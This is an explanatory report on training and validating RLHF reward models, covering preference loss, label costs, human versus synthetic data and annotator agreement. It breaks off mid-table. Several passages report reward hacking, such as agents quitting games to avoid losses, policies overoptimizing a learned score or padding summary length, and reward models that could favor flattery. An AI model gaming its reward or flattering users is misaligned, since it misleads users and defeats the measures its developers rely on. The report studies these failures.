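# Training reward models on human preference data: cost, instability and the problem of validation

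## How a reward model is trained and what it would mean to validate one

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number that estimates how much people would like the response. Developers train it on human comparisons, in which a person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. After training on many thousands of these choices, the network gives higher numbers to the kind of response people pick. Developers then use these numbers in place of human judgment to train a language model to produce responses that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the language model being trained is called the policy.

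### Why use a stand-in for human judgment

Reinforcement learning improves a system by rewarding its attempts, so each attempt needs a numerical score. The rules of an Atari game supply one, but nobody has a formula for how good a piece of career advice is. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) collects cases in which designers wrote a formula anyway and got behavior they had not intended. Some agents piled up intermediate rewards without reaching the goal, and others quit a game early to avoid losing points. Text summarization did have a formula, ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) treats it as only a rough proxy for quality.

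People could supply the reward by grading each attempt, but there are too many attempts. OpenAI's web article on the same work, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, reports that the summarization policy went through a million training episodes, each with one summary and one reward. At a minute each, grading them would take nearly 17,000 hours. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) had already described the same problem with simulated robots, calling direct human reward "prohibitively expensive". People therefore judged only a small sample of the robots' behavior, and a model fitted to those judgments supplied the rewards for the rest. Contractors compared video clips one or two seconds long, took three to five seconds over each pair, and gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

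"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" used comparisons instead of absolute scores because people found comparisons easier to give in some domains, and they were just as useful for learning. Comparisons also require less skill than demonstrations. Someone who can't steer a simulated robot through a backflip can still tell which of two attempts looks more like one, and about an hour of these comparisons was enough to train the robot to do a backflip.

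### Collecting the comparisons

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the recipe that later projects took as their template, and uses it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into a model called InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and GPT-3 was trained to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, produces a policy that answers a question where the raw model might just continue the text.

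Labelers then ranked between four and nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts. Ranking nine responses produces 36 preference pairs and is much faster than judging each pair separately. Each pair consists of the prompt, two responses and a label for the one the labeler preferred.

The reward model starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model. Ouyang and colleagues removed its final layer, which turns the network's internal state into probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word), and had the network output a single number instead. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for the 175-billion-parameter policy, partly to save compute and partly because training a larger reward model could be unstable.

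### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

Labels are choices and the policy needs scores. The Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 method for estimating scores from paired comparisons, connects the two. It makes the chance that a person prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$, given prompt $x$, depend only on the difference between their rewards $r$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

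The symbol $\sigma$ stands for the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Chess ratings work the same way: the gap between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other. To fit the reward model, developers minimize the average over all pairs of

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the response the labeler preferred and $y_l$ the other one.

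Suppose the reward model gives 2.0 to the preferred response and 1.0 to the other. The gap is 1.0, so the predicted chance of the labeler's choice is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73%, and the loss is about 0.31. If the labeler had chosen the other response, the predicted chance of that choice would have been 27% and the loss 1.31. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69 whichever response the labeler chooses. Each training step widens the gap on a correctly ranked pair, but the effect weakens as the gap grows, because the gradient is proportional to the probability still assigned to the wrong choice. That probability is 0.27 in the example and under 0.05 once the gap reaches 3.

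Only the gap between two scores affects the prediction, so scores of 102 and 101 give the same prediction as 2.0 and 1.0. A single score therefore has no meaning until someone chooses a zero point. Ouyang and colleagues shifted all scores so that the labelers' own example answers averaged 0. The formula allows for human mistakes on close calls, but its predicted chance of a mistake approaches zero as the gap widens, even though people sometimes make mistakes on easy pairs. To account for this, Christiano and colleagues assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which caps every predicted preference at 95%.

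Developers usually evaluate a trained reward model by its held-out accuracy, which is how often it gives the preferred response the higher score on preference pairs kept out of training. Random guessing would give about 50% accuracy. Accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the gap between the two scores, so a pair scored 1.01 and 1.00 counts as much as a pair scored 2.0 and 1.0.

### Training the policy against the score

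With the reward model fixed, the policy trains to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

This is the average score of the policy's responses minus a penalty for drifting from its starting point. The drift is the KL divergence between the current policy $\pi$ and the starting policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. It is calculated by taking the natural logarithm of how many times more probable each of the policy's responses has become, then averaging over the responses. A response that is now three times as probable contributes about 1.1. If $\beta$, the strength of the penalty, is 0.1, the penalty subtracts 0.11 from that response's score. The penalty guards against overoptimization, in which the score keeps rising after the quality it is meant to measure has stopped improving or begun to fall.

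The standard algorithm for maximizing the reward is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Lambert (2026) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and another network, the value function, predicts the scores. The update makes a response's tokens more probable if the response scored above the prediction and less probable if it scored below. PPO also limits how far one batch can move the policy. Once a token's probability has shifted in the desired direction by more than a set fraction, that token stops contributing to the update.

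Best-of-n sampling uses the same scores without changing the policy's weights. It draws n responses to a prompt, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one, so each answer takes n times as much compute to generate.

Developers can repeat the process by collecting comparisons on the improved policy's responses (on-policy data) and fitting a new reward model to them. Ouyang and colleagues did some of this, but most of their comparisons came from the supervised policies that preceded PPO. Their reward model therefore often scored responses from a kind of policy that had supplied little of its training data. This mismatch between the responses in the training data and the responses to be scored is called distribution shift.

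### From Atari games to late 2026

Kaufmann and colleagues trace the modern form of the idea to 2011, when two groups independently proposed learning from preferences between behaviors instead of numerical rewards. Christiano and colleagues scaled it up to deep neural networks in 2017, on Atari games and simulated robots. Trials on language models began in 2019, and in the summarization work of 2020, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback outperformed a 12-billion-parameter model trained only to imitate human-written summaries. InstructGPT extended the method to general instructions in 2022. Labelers preferred the answers of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI released ChatGPT later that year and said it had used the same methods, with slight differences in data collection.

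Language models are now trained on rewards that a program can check as well as on learned rewards. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or runs tests on a piece of code. Lambert reports that most such setups use no learned reward model. Much of the recent growth has been in this kind of training. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, a December lecture, cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training (everything after the initial training on web text) rose from 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined compute in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026. The estimate does not separate preference rewards from checkable ones, but Lambert describes the big runs as agents working through about a million training environments, which is very different from rating chat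 answers.

Preference rewards are still used for tasks whose results no program can check. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ordered the eight stages of *Rufus-Air*, an open training recipe from Amazon, roughly by how easily a policy could game the reward. They put mathematics and code early and RLHF last, because they thought RLHF carried a real risk of gaming. The final stage raised the model's win rate on the creative-writing part of the benchmark Arena-Hard from 38.6% to 53.0%. An LLM judge, a language model that compares responses in place of a person, decides those wins, and Chang and colleagues commissioned no new human labels for any stage. Training can evidently still be called RLHF when it uses little new human feedback, and several newer methods also drop the separate reward model.

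### Three things "validated" can mean

Someone who reports having validated a reward model may be making any of three claims:

1. The model predicts new labels of the same kind as those it was fitted to.
2. The model predicts human judgments of the outputs that an optimized policy produces.
3. Those judgments express what people want.

Held-out accuracy measures how well a reward model predicts new labels. Ouyang and colleagues made the test a little harder than usual by dividing their labelers into five groups, training reward models on four groups and testing on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the labelers left out and 72.4% on those used in training. The drop is small, so the models had learned more than the quirks of particular people. Both figures are also close to the rate at which two labelers agreed with each other, about 73%. But all the labelers worked for the same project under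 the same instructions, so the result may not hold for other people.

Accuracy on held-out comparisons doesn't show how well a reward model scores the outputs of an optimized policy. If all the comparisons come from a model that never flatters its users, the held-out pairs contain no flattery either, so accuracy is the same whether the reward model would score flattery high or low. If it would score flattery high, PPO will push the policy toward it. Detecting this requires comparing the reward model's scores with people's judgments of the optimized policy's responses. OpenAI did this in 2020 with summarization policies trained under stronger and weaker KL penalties, and found that optimizing the reward model eventually made the summaries worse.

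A good policy doesn't by itself validate the reward model used to train it. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, so training against the reward model helped. But this result compares two policies. It doesn't show whether the reward model could tell InstructGPT's better answers from its worse ones, which any further training would depend on.

Whether the judgments express what people want is a question of construct validity, the term in psychology and the social sciences for whether a measurement captures what its makers intend. A reward model could match every label and still lack construct validity. InstructGPT's labelers wrote some of the prompts themselves, but they had to guess what customers wanted from the prompts that customers had submitted. The labelers were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they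 followed instructions written by OpenAI's researchers, which changed during the project. When labelers produced the training data, they put helpfulness first for potentially harmful requests, so on those prompts the reward model was fitted to a priority that its makers did not hold. In the final evaluation, labelers put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about".

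The summarization work has a milder case, in which labelers tended to prefer longer summaries and the policies converged on the longest length allowed. People preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time, or 65% after controlling for length. The labelers may have valued fuller coverage, which the policy was right to supply, or they might have wanted shorter summaries if they had been reading for their own purposes. More labels from the same people under the same instructions would not show which explanation is correct.

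## What human preference data costs

Developers who want human comparisons usually buy them from a company that recruits and manages labelers. These contracts are private, so outsiders depend on the few buyers who write about them. *Preference Data*, Lambert's chapter in the RLHF textbook, gives one of the more detailed accounts. In *Lecture 8* of the accompanying course, Lambert recalls buying human data for a team at the AI company Hugging Face.

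### How a contract runs

A buyer first has to find a vendor with labelers to spare. Vendors favor customers with large budgets or well-known names, so a new team may have to wait. Some vendors discount the first batches to win further orders. Lambert also reports that some vendors delivered the data they owed only after the customer threatened legal or financial action. Default contract terms often forbid the buyer from publishing the data, which may help explain why, as of 2026, no open model comes with both its full human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it.

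Buyer and vendor then agree on instructions for the labelers, in a long document that sets priorities and covers corner cases. Outsiders rarely see these documents. OpenAI published its instructions for InstructGPT and later deleted them, though Lambert keeps a copy online. The buyer also chooses a rating scale. A five-point scale lets the labeler mark a tie, while an eight-point scale forces a choice and records how strong it is. Most developers reduce each rating to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, which discards the strength of the preference.

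Vendors deliver labels in weekly batches. Lambert gives the example of a small contract that costs about $500,000 and runs for six weeks. In the first weeks, the buyer and vendor narrow the goals and adjust the method based on what the labelers have produced. The buyer discards much of this early data because of quality problems. If a buyer pays $1 per label and discards a third of the labels, each remaining label has cost $1.50.

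By week four or five, the new labels should be visibly improving the model, but the buyer needs a training pipeline that can take in each batch as it arrives to check this. A first-time buyer may not have one, and may spend the last weeks paying for comparisons of responses from a model it has little confidence in. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of preference data probably never reaches a final model.

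Preference data also becomes less useful as the policy changes. Lambert recommends on-policy data, meaning labels on responses from the model being trained, because models differ in the responses they tend to produce, but acknowledges that the need for it is not well documented. If the policy often fails to answer the question in week one, for example, labelers will mostly pick whichever response answers it, and the reward model will learn to tell answers from non-answers. If a better policy answers every time by week six, its responses will differ in accuracy or tone instead, which the old labels hardly cover. A team can't always wait for the better policy before collecting labels, because vendors schedule their labelers weeks or months ahead.

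### What one label costs

Published prices for a human label differ by a factor of about a hundred. Lambert's *Synthetic Data & Distillation* puts the 2026 price at $1 or more, sometimes above $10. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports $0.10 to $0.70 per label for a family of reward models from Skywork AI. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compares human data with synthetic data (pairs that language models both write and label) and uses an estimate of $1.30 per human label.

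| Source | Price | What the price covers |
|---|---|---|
| Lambert, human label | $1 to over $10 | A rough market price, with no breakdown |
| Liu and colleagues, human label | $0.10 to $0.70 | Checking a pair that already exists, partly with unpaid labor |
| Banerjee and colleagues, human pair | $1.30 | Crowdworkers' pay only |
| Lambert, AI label | Under $0.01 | Feedback from a model such as GPT-4o |
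| Banerjee and colleagues, synthetic pair | $0.01 to $0.02 | Writing the prompt and both responses, then judging them 32 times |

Skywork's price is low partly because the labelers judged pairs from public datasets, so the company didn't have to produce new prompts or responses. Fewer than 20 people did the work, including some of the paper's authors, who took no pay. Each label took between ten seconds and five minutes. The team produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total, for at most about $80,000. If the $0.70 labels were the ones that took five minutes, they cost $8.40 per hour of work.

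Banerjee and colleagues derived their $1.30 figure from a 2022 project by Ganguli and colleagues, who paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for about 39,000 to 45,000 samples. That project was red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful replies, so the work differed from ordinary comparison. The $1.30 is an estimate of the wages needed to commission similar data today. It excludes the vendor's margin, the time spent on instructions and discarded batches. Lambert's range is probably closer to what a buyer pays. At those prices, a $500,000 contract buys 50,000 to 500,000 labels before discards.

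The synthetic helpfulness data cost $1,068. Of that, $1,053 went to having the judge evaluate each pair 32 times, at about 0.03 cents per verdict.

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while cheaper AI labels are consistent but can repeat the same mistake throughout a dataset. He reports that AI companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

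### Human and synthetic data on the same budget

Banerjee and colleagues compared human and synthetic data at equal cost, whereas earlier comparisons usually used equal numbers of pairs. They trained three open base models (Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B) on $100, $200, $300, $400 and $1,000 worth of each kind of data. For helpfulness, $100 buys 76 human pairs or about 9,800 synthetic ones. Since even $1,000 buys only 769 human pairs, they added a $13,000 budget for human data only, which buys 10,000 pairs.

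The human pairs came from four public datasets. Three covered helpfulness: HelpSteer3, whose annotators followed explicit guidelines; Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data (HH); and SHP, which infers preferences from the scores of Reddit comments. The fourth, TL;DR, covered summarization and contains OpenAI's 2020 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. For the synthetic pairs, an 8-billion-parameter model played a random persona, wrote a conversation or a post, and then wrote two candidate responses. A 32-billion-parameter model picked the better response by majority vote.

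Each base model first learned to imitate the preferred responses. It then went through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. For each of 2,048 test prompts, an LLM judge, gpt-oss-20b, compared the policy's response with the preferred response in the test set. The policy's win rate is the share of comparisons it won.

Synthetic data produced most of its helpfulness gains within the first few hundred dollars. Llama and Qwen then leveled off, while Olmo got worse. At $1,000, Olmo's win rate had fallen from 87.6% to 79.4%, and the share of its responses that broke off mid-sentence had risen from 5.5% to 17.5%. Spending up to $1,000 on human data from HelpSteer3 left all three models close to where they had started. At $13,000, HelpSteer3 beat the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen but not for Olmo. The helpfulness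 experiments tested no budget between $1,000 and $13,000, so human data may catch up well before $13,000. The choice of human dataset also mattered, since training on SHP lowered all three models' win rates below their untrained levels.

On summarization, human data never matched synthetic data, which produced most of its improvement within the first $100. Before training, Olmo and Llama won almost no comparisons, and $1,000 of human data barely changed that. Both improved sharply at $13,000, but Llama still won only 59% of comparisons, against 72% with synthetic data. Qwen could already summarize before training, winning 41% of comparisons. Training on 230 human preference pairs cut that to 20%. Qwen needed about 6,000 pairs, or $7,800, to get back to 42%, and reached 53% with 12,000 pairs.

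Splitting $13,000 between human and synthetic preference pairs didn't help. Banerjee and colleagues spent 95% to 99% of the money on human pairs, because synthetic pairs are so cheap that spending 90% on human pairs would still have bought about 14 synthetic pairs for every human one. In nearly every case, the mixture did worse than the better source alone. Llama's win rate on summarization, for example, was between 52% and 56%.

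All these results depend on the LLM judge. To check it, two of the authors labeled 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, the judge agreed with them 72% and 76% of the time, and they agreed with each other 80% of the time. On summarization, the judge agreed with them 78% and 66% of the time, but they agreed with each other only 60% of the time, where chance would give 50%. With 50 comparisons, a rate of 72% has a margin of error of about 12 points, so this check can't rule out a modest bias toward policies trained on synthetic data.

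The summarization prompts give some reason to suspect that the judge favored policies trained on synthetic labels. The prompt used to label the synthetic summaries and the prompt used to judge the final ones start with the same question and share most of their criteria. OpenAI's labelers had worked years earlier under OpenAI's own instructions, so the synthetic labels probably matched the judge's criteria more closely. The known bias of LLM judges toward long answers is a less likely explanation, because the policies trained on synthetic data wrote shorter responses on average.

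The experiment also used no reward model, so it doesn't show how well one trained on the same pairs would score new responses. Much of the early advantage of synthetic data may have come from the imitation step. A base model that can barely write a summary probably learns more from copying thousands of examples than from copying 76. In ordinary RLHF, the policy has already had supervised fine-tuning, which would reduce this advantage.

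The comparison also depends on the assumed price. Banerjee and colleagues varied it between $1.00 and $1.60 and found the same trends, but published prices vary much more. The 10,000 human pairs would cost $1,000 at Skywork's lowest price and $100,000 at Lambert's $10 per pair. At the Skywork price, human data would compete with synthetic data on helpfulness for the same budget.

### Curating pairs that already exist

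Skywork paid people mainly to find out which existing labels it could trust. Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Over 99% contained prompts or responses written by language models. Only the first of the two curation stages used human labelers.

In the first stage, LLMs attached notes to each pair. The notes gave the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what a good response should do, and how to judge this particular pair. Human labelers checked a small set of pairs with the help of these notes. They could use search engines and LLMs, but had to make the final decision themselves. The team then repeated three steps eight times, adding more human-checked pairs as it went:

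1. Train a reward model on the LLM-labeled pairs and test it on the human-checked ones.
2. For each human-checked pair, pull similar pairs from the unchecked pool, and pull more of them where the reward model did badly. A wrongly ranked pair brings in eight others, while one ranked correctly with 75% confidence brings in two.
3. Have several LLMs label the new pairs, using similar human-checked pairs as examples, and combine their votes.

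The first stage produced about a million pairs. The second stage filtered the remaining tens of millions automatically. A pair could stay if its original label matched the ranking of the best reward model from the first stage. Otherwise, the researchers used LLMs to decide. Liu and colleagues also trained a "gold" reward model on only the human-checked pairs, and kept pairs whose original label matched both the gold model's ranking and the ranking from either the LLMs or the best reward model. In total, they kept 26 million of the 40 million pairs.

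One experiment tested the value of curation on an early version of a preference dataset with 16 million pairs. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs left the reward model no better than the one trained on the small starting set. With curated pairs, the average score on reward-model benchmarks kept rising as the data grew. About 290,000 curated pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter reward model to beat the previous best open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

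Most of the improvement seems to have come from human work. In a test on the first round, curation by LLMs alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, while human curation raised it by 2.3. Another test varied how much help labelers received. When they saw only the conversation and the two responses, the gain was 0.4 points. It rose to 1.1 with the LLM-written notes and to 3.2 with notes, search engines and other tools. The three groups of pairs in this test could differ by up to 0.6 points anyway, so quick, unaided choices, the cheapest human labels to collect, may have added nothing.

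The reward model trained on the public pairs was useful even though the pairs were not on-policy data for any model Skywork went on to train. A Llama-3.1-8B policy trained against it averaged 40.9 on four chat benchmarks, compared with 34.4 for the same policy trained against an older and larger Skywork reward model. This comparison doesn't show whether fresh on-policy labels would have worked better.

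Liu and colleagues also suggest how to spend $50,000, which would buy 100,000 human-checked pairs at $0.50 each. They propose instead buying 50,000 human-checked pairs for $25,000, then spending the rest on 500,000 LLM-labeled pairs at $0.05 each and several million automatically filtered pairs at $0.01 each. This plan goes over budget, because the LLM-labeled pairs would use up the remaining $25,000 and even two million filtered pairs would cost another $20,000.

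### Sending only some pairs to people

Another way to save money is to let an LLM label most pairs and ask people to label the rest. *Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024) describes an early version from the Allen Institute for AI. The researchers collected both human and GPT-4 labels for more than 10,000 pairs. They fitted a statistical model that predicts a reward model's score on the benchmark RewardBench from the kinds of pairs people labeled. This let them compare many mixtures of human and GPT-4 labels without training a reward model on each.

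The best mixture used human labels for about 37% of the pairs and beat the all-human dataset. Human labels helped most on moderately sensitive or complex prompts. Miranda suggests that simple prompts may not need a person and that very complex ones may be just as hard for people. Building the predictor required both kinds of label, so the method saves money only when developers reuse the predictor on new data. The researchers reported similar results on other existing datasets.

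Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, report a much larger saving. GPT-4o first labels every pair, and a reward model is trained on those labels. The researchers then rank the pairs by how strongly the reward model's scores support GPT-4o's choice. Pairs with strong support keep their labels. Where the scores strongly favor the other response, the researchers reverse the label without human review. Human annotators start by labeling the pairs ranked just above that group, where the scores are less decisive. The next reward model is trained on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the pairs whose labels seem safest. The process then repeats.

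Xu and colleagues tested this on HH and TL;DR. Human labels for 6% of the HH pairs raised the reward model's accuracy on test pairs from 74.7% to 89.6%. On TL;DR, labels for 7% raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. At $1.30 a label, 6% of the 161,000 HH pairs would cost about $12,600, compared with $209,000 for all of them. The choice of pairs mattered, because the same number of human labels on randomly chosen HH pairs gave about a sixteenth of the improvement. This fits with Banerjee and colleagues' poor results with mixtures, since nobody had picked out the pairs on which a person would help most.

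But Xu and colleagues collected no new human labels. They took the "human" labels from existing datasets, which contain mistakes. To correct these, they trained a reward model on all the original labels and reversed every label that conflicted with its scores, which was 25% of the labels in HH and 20% in TL;DR. Every "human" label in the training data then matched a reward model's ranking, which another reward model can probably learn more easily than people's actual choices. Producing these labels also required the full set of human labels. The method may still save a lot of labeling on a new project, but the 6–7% figure doesn't show how much.

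### Compute

Training adds to the cost of labels. Banerjee and colleagues used about 9,650 GPU-hours for all their experiments, which would cost about $4,800 even at 50 cents an hour. Writing and judging both synthetic datasets cost about $3,200. Liu and colleagues trained their reward models on 64 Nvidia H800 GPUs and stopped at 8 billion parameters, partly because of training costs. They cut training compute by about 35% by processing more pairs in each step, without changing final performance.

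Measuring held-out accuracy takes little compute, because the reward model only has to score the two responses in each pair. Finding out whether the reward model improves a policy takes much more, because the policy has to be trained. Checking the result against human judgment also means buying more labels.

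## How reliable the human labels are

Each preference label records one person's choice on one occasion. Someone else, or the same person a few days later, might have chosen the other response. Developers usually check for this by giving the same pairs of responses to two people and measuring how often they make the same choice, which is called inter-annotator agreement.

### How often people agree

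Published agreement rates run from barely above the 50% expected by chance to about 80%. The older rates come from OpenAI's InstructGPT and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), and from Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). The newer ones include rates from *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), in which people judged which of two arguments was more persuasive, and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), in which people judged answers to questions they had once put to ChatGPT.

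| Source | Who judged what | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Two labelers, summaries | 72% |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Two OpenAI researchers, summaries | 73% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Two labelers who produced training data, answers to instructions | 72.6% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Two labelers who produced no training data, answers to instructions | 77.3% |
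| Anthropic, 2022 | A researcher and a crowdworker, open-ended chat | About 63% |
| Banerjee and colleagues | Two authors, 50 pairs of chat answers | 80% |
| Banerjee and colleagues | Two authors, 50 pairs of summaries | 60% |
| *STATe-of-Thoughts* | Two annotators, persuasiveness of arguments | 56.0% |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | The same person three days apart, answers to their own questions | 68.0% |

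Anthropic's researchers called their own agreement figure poor. They had let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" meant, and had chosen which workers to keep by the quality of their writing rather than by how often they agreed with others. But selection doesn't always raise agreement. InstructGPT's second group of labelers didn't take the screening test that the first group had passed, yet they agreed with each other more often than the first group did.

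People who understand a task in the same way still disagree about how to label it. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early OpenAI project, labelers picked the best of four texts. The researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, where chance would give 25%. They agreed with the hired labelers only 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another.

An agreement rate is hard to interpret without knowing how ties were counted, because that choice can change the rate substantially. *MindTailor* (2026), a paper on emotional-support chatbots, cites a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues in which people agreed about 63% of the time when "tie" counted as an answer and 81% when ties were left out.

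Labelers can agree often and still be wrong. *TaP* (2025), which describes a method for generating preference data, reports that LLM labelers agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, well above the rate among people. But models with similar training could easily make the same mistakes.

### The accuracy ceiling

If people disagree about a pair, no reward model can match all of their labels. The agreement rate therefore limits the best possible held-out accuracy, if raters judge independently and come from the same pool.

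Take one pair, and let $q$ be the share of raters who would choose the more popular response. The best prediction is always the popular response, and it matches a random rater's label with probability $q$. Two random raters agree if both choose the popular response or both choose the other one, which has probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$. Now let $t$ be the margin between the two responses, so that $q = (1+t)/2$. A pair that splits raters 84 to 16 has a margin of 0.68. In terms of the margin,

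$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1+t^2}{2}, \qquad \text{best accuracy} = \frac{1+t}{2}.$$

Averaging over all pairs, an agreement rate of $a$ means that the average of $t^2$ is $2a-1$. Margins lie between 0 and 1, so $t$ is never smaller than $t^2$, and the average margin is at least $2a-1$. An average also can't exceed the square root of the average square, so the average margin is at most $\sqrt{2a-1}$. Putting these limits into the formula for accuracy gives

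$$a \;\le\; \text{best accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}.$$

For InstructGPT's rate of 73%, $2a-1$ is 0.46 and its square root is 0.68, so the ceiling lies between 73% and 84%. For a rate of 63%, it lies between 63% and 75.5%.

The range is wide because very different datasets can have the same agreement rate. Suppose raters are unanimous on 46% of pairs and split evenly on the other 54%. Two raters then agree 73% of the time, and the best possible model also reaches 73%, because it can only guess on the even splits. If raters instead split 84 to 16 on every pair, two of them still agree 73% of the time, but a model that always picks the response most raters prefer reaches 84%. A reward model with 70% accuracy would be 3 points below the maximum on the first dataset and 14 points below it on the second. So InstructGPT's reward models may have had room to improve, even though they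 predicted labels about as well as a second labeler would.

A third label per pair helps narrow the range of possible ceilings on a reward model's accuracy. When OpenAI's summarization team took the majority choice of three labelers, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. If all the disagreement had come from pairs on which labelers were evenly split, a majority vote would have changed nothing, since the majority of three coin flips is still a coin flip. If labelers had favored one summary by the same margin on every pair, the vote should have raised agreement to about 78%. The actual result is close to that, which suggests a ceiling nearer 83% than 72% for those labels. This is a rough inference, because the team had enough repeated labels for only part of the data.

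Anthropic's 63% needs a further caution because it measures how often researchers agreed with crowdworkers, and the two groups may have had different standards. If they did, crowdworkers may have agreed with each other much more often, in which case 75.5% is not an upper limit on how accurately a model can predict their labels. The 63% is still a lower limit for the best possible predictor, because a researcher's choice matches the crowdworker's label that often. A 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on this data reached about 72%, according to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023).

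The best evidence that a reward model is below the ceiling is another model that predicts the same labels better. On the clearest preferences in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, Skywork's reward models averaged 58.8% accuracy, while a small model that combined a dozen features of the responses, fitted to other participants' choices, reached 72.8%. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) tested ten language models on Anthropic's HH data. With only the text, all ten had a ROC-AUC below 0.74, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Adding measures of length, refusal, toxicity and similarity to the prompt raised the best score to 0.84, so the text-only models had probably failed to use some information that predicts the labels.

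These limits apply to single labels. The majority choice of several people is easier to predict because voting removes some of the noise. The 56% agreement in *STATe-of-Thoughts* implies a ceiling of at most 67% for single labels, yet an LLM judge matched the human majority 72% of the time. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) reports that LLM-derived labels matched the majority of three raters on 81.3% of 400 pairs of replies to people with dementia. The raters agreed with each other only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Neither the 72% nor the 81.3% is comparable with held-out accuracy on individual labels.

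### Carelessness, ambiguous pairs and differences of opinion

A developer can't tell what to fix from a low agreement rate alone, because labelers disagree for different reasons. Careless labelers need better pay or supervision. Pairs of responses with no clear winner need a "tie" option. If labelers disagree because they want different things, their labels may all be accurate.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, show why labels alone can't separate these cases. They studied the kind of label that chatbot users give when an app shows them two answers and asks which is better. In their model, a user chooses response A with probability

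$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\,\big(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\big),$$

where $p$ is the share of all people who prefer A and $\eta$ is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full care. If 60% of people prefer A and the user is fully attentive, the user chooses A 60% of the time. If everyone prefers A but the user's attentiveness is only 0.2, the result is also 60%.

To identify inattentive users, Cai and Li draw each pair of answers from two language models, one stronger than the other, and have experts estimate how often the stronger model's answers are better. Users who choose the stronger model's answers less often than expected get a low attentiveness score, and the method drops their labels. This can catch people who click at random, but a careful user who prefers the weaker model's style would get the lowest score.

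Asking the same person twice rules out differences between people as a cause of inconsistent labels. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged 75 pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one response "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". With so few people and pairs, the overall rate could easily be ten points off. Still, much of the inconsistency clearly came from people changing their own judgments, most often on close calls, as one would expect if ambiguous pairs were a main cause.

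Some of these choices may not reflect a preference the labeler held before being asked. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that when one response is more accurate and the other more fluent, people often judge by whichever quality stands out. It recommends asking about each quality separately or telling labelers how to weigh them. It also recommends letting labelers answer "unsure" without penalty and giving them enough time that they don't need to rush.

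Differences of opinion show up when people are consistent with themselves but not with each other. If labelers repeated their own choices 90% of the time but matched other people's only 70%, most of the disagreement would come from differences between people. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) reviews research in which disagreement followed this pattern. In one study, annotators' beliefs and identities affected which posts they labeled toxic. In another, models that kept each annotator's perspective could outperform models trained on majority votes.

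### Noise estimates for public datasets

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much of several public datasets is mislabeled. It uses Cleanlab, an open-source tool that flags labels contradicted by a classifier's predictions.

| Dataset | Who labeled it | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
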